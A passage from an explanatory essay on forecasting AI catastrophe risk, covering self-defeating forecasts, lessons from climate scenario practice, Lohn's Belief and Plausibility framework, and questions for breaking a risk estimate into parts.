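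In the formula, a forecast is self-defeating when publishing the risk, R, changes the chance that society acts, a. Suppose the baseline risk is 40% and society's steps would remove 90% of it. Suppose also that the chance of action would be 20% if nobody expected any danger, and that each percentage point of published risk raises it by two points. With a forecast of 5%, few people take the danger seriously, so the chance of action is only 30% and the real risk is 29.2%. A forecast of 40% makes action certain, which reduces the real risk to 4%. The forecast matches the real risk only if it is about 19%.

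Sometimes no forecast can come true. Suppose governments have a 90% chance of acting if the published risk is at least 20%, and a 30% chance otherwise. If the real risk is then 7.6% after a forecast of at least 20% and 29.2% after a lower one, any published forecast will be wrong. An honest forecaster can still publish the baseline risk, the effectiveness of government action and the rule governments seem to follow.

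*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* suggests that people predict disaster in order to prevent it. A reader who suspects this might discount every alarming figure, including those meant literally. Giving the parts of a forecast separately protects the forecaster from that suspicion, because someone who wants to raise the alarm can do it with the baseline.

James, one of the sceptics in the 2023 study, described a related problem as the "warning paradox". He thought his own forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried people work hard to prevent disasters. Their forecasts, he added, might be high partly because people like him were relaxed. Both forecasts could be reasonable as long as neither side changes. But if the researchers defer to James and stop working on prevention, he loses his reason for optimism. He should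 therefore say that his estimate assumes the researchers stay worried, an assumption that someone who only averaged the two forecasts would miss.

Most forecasts probably have no such effect, because few people in power read them. The problem is serious for a forecast like the Imperial College team's estimate of 250,000 deaths, which a government read on the day it changed its policy.

### How climate researchers do it

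Climate researchers face the same difficulty, since future warming depends on what governments do about it. They therefore separate climate policy from their other social and economic assumptions. Five scenarios for the century, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, differ in population, economic growth, technology and cooperation between countries. Modellers first calculate each scenario's emissions assuming no new climate policy, then run it again with policies strict enough to meet a chosen target. Because nothing else in the scenario changes, the difference between the two runs shows the policies' effect.

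Without new policies, the stories lead to roughly 3°C to 5°C of warming by 2100, so "no new policy" covers a range of futures. The stories also affect what policy can achieve. In the story where countries are rivals and cooperate little, no modelling team found a way to keep warming to about 1.5°C. An AI forecaster could likewise find that a treaty that works well in one story is impossible in another.

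Careful scenarios can still mislead people if they have the wrong label. An older set included a very high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, which many scientists and journalists called "business as usual". The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that it generally required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Readers who took it for the likely result of present policies would get too gloomy a forecast. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario later that year. They pointed out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it, and argued that it was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century.

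They were partly arguing about different periods, since a scenario can match 15 years of emissions and still be wrong by 2100. The label also combined two claims: that emissions would be this high if governments did nothing new, and that the world was heading there. Researchers preparing the next set of scenarios have since judged emissions that high implausible, because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Policy is a reason to reject the second claim but not the first. Cheaper renewables count against both, but they are hard to classify because government subsidies helped make solar panels cheap.

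AI forecasters will have the same trouble deciding which safety research and company safeguards belong in the baseline. They should at least date the baseline. A baseline of "no steps beyond those already in place" included Biden's executive order in 2023 but not in 2026, so the estimated risk under it could have risen between those years without any change in the technology.

### The case against a single probability

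A forecaster who estimates every part separately may still be putting precise numbers on things nobody knows. Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that probability is the wrong tool when the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance.

Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six definitely has a star and as many as four might, though someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might say one third, since one of the three visible sides has one. Lohn calls one sixth the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. He calls four sixths its Plausibility, meaning what is left after subtracting the evidence against it. The difference, three sixths, is ignorance about the unseen sides.

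For AI, he would have experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates a probability by comparing the first two and leaving out the third, so very different opinions can produce the same 25%:

| | Expert with no ignorance | Expert with almost complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (Belief) | 25% | 0.1% |
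| Certainty of no catastrophe | 75% | 0.3% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 99.6% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

The first expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring. The second has hardly any evidence and can't rule out a catastrophe. Lohn points out that the two groups in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, although their initial probabilities differed by a factor of 250. They would then have disagreed only about how much evidence there was against it. He made up these figures to show what was possible, because nobody had asked the participants about their ignorance.

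Ignorance also matters when somebody combines the opinions of independent experts, because the result doesn't depend only on how certain each expert is of a catastrophe. Suppose one is 15% certain and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, they have two separate reasons for concern and none for reassurance, so the combined Belief rises to 32%. If the rest is belief that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling their disagreement.

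Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Experts who have read the same articles aren't independent, so their judgments have to be combined by another method, which works more like an average. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He mainly wants to help people think and talk about risk more clearly.

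Calling the second expert's opinion a 25% probability relies on evidence that covers only 0.4% of the question, and someone who knew so little might just as reasonably say 5% or 50%. But a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7% would justify a government spending almost any amount on preventing a catastrophe, so officials would still need something like a probability to choose between policies.

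Lohn's questions may therefore be more useful for the separate parts of an estimate than for the total. Suppose a forecaster with a baseline of 40% thinks society's steps would remove 90% of the risk. Of the information she would need to predict whether society will act, she finds that 30% favors action, 10% favors inaction, and 60% is missing. By Lohn's method, the probability of action is 75% and her estimate of the risk is 13%. But depending on the missing information, the probability of action could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, which would put the risk between 29.2% and 7.6%. She now knows that her uncertainty is about politics, which she could not have learned from the 13% alone.

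### Questions to ask

Anyone who hears a risk estimate can take it apart with these questions:

- What counts as a catastrophe, and by what date?
- What would your estimate be if nobody took any steps beyond those in place today?
- Which steps do you expect people to take, and how likely is it that they will take them in time?
- How much of the risk would those steps remove, and does that hold for misuse as well as for misaligned AI?
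- How would your last two answers change if capabilities rose much faster or more slowly than you expect, and how likely is each?
- When you imagine a law passing, are you also imagining that AI has become more alarming?
- Would your estimate still hold if everyone believed it?
- How strong is the evidence for each answer, how strong is the evidence against it, and how much do you simply not know?

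The last step is to check that the answers fit together. If someone says there is a 10% chance of an event and a 50% risk of catastrophe if it happens, their overall risk can't be 1%, because the event alone contributes 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise answers like these, and only six of 647 sets remained impossible. Answers that pass this check can still be wrong.

Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20%, then gives a baseline risk of 30%, an 80% chance that society acts, and a 75% reduction in risk if it does. Those answers imply an overall risk of 12%. Perhaps the person has less faith in society than they said, or perhaps they gave the 20% figure partly as a warning.
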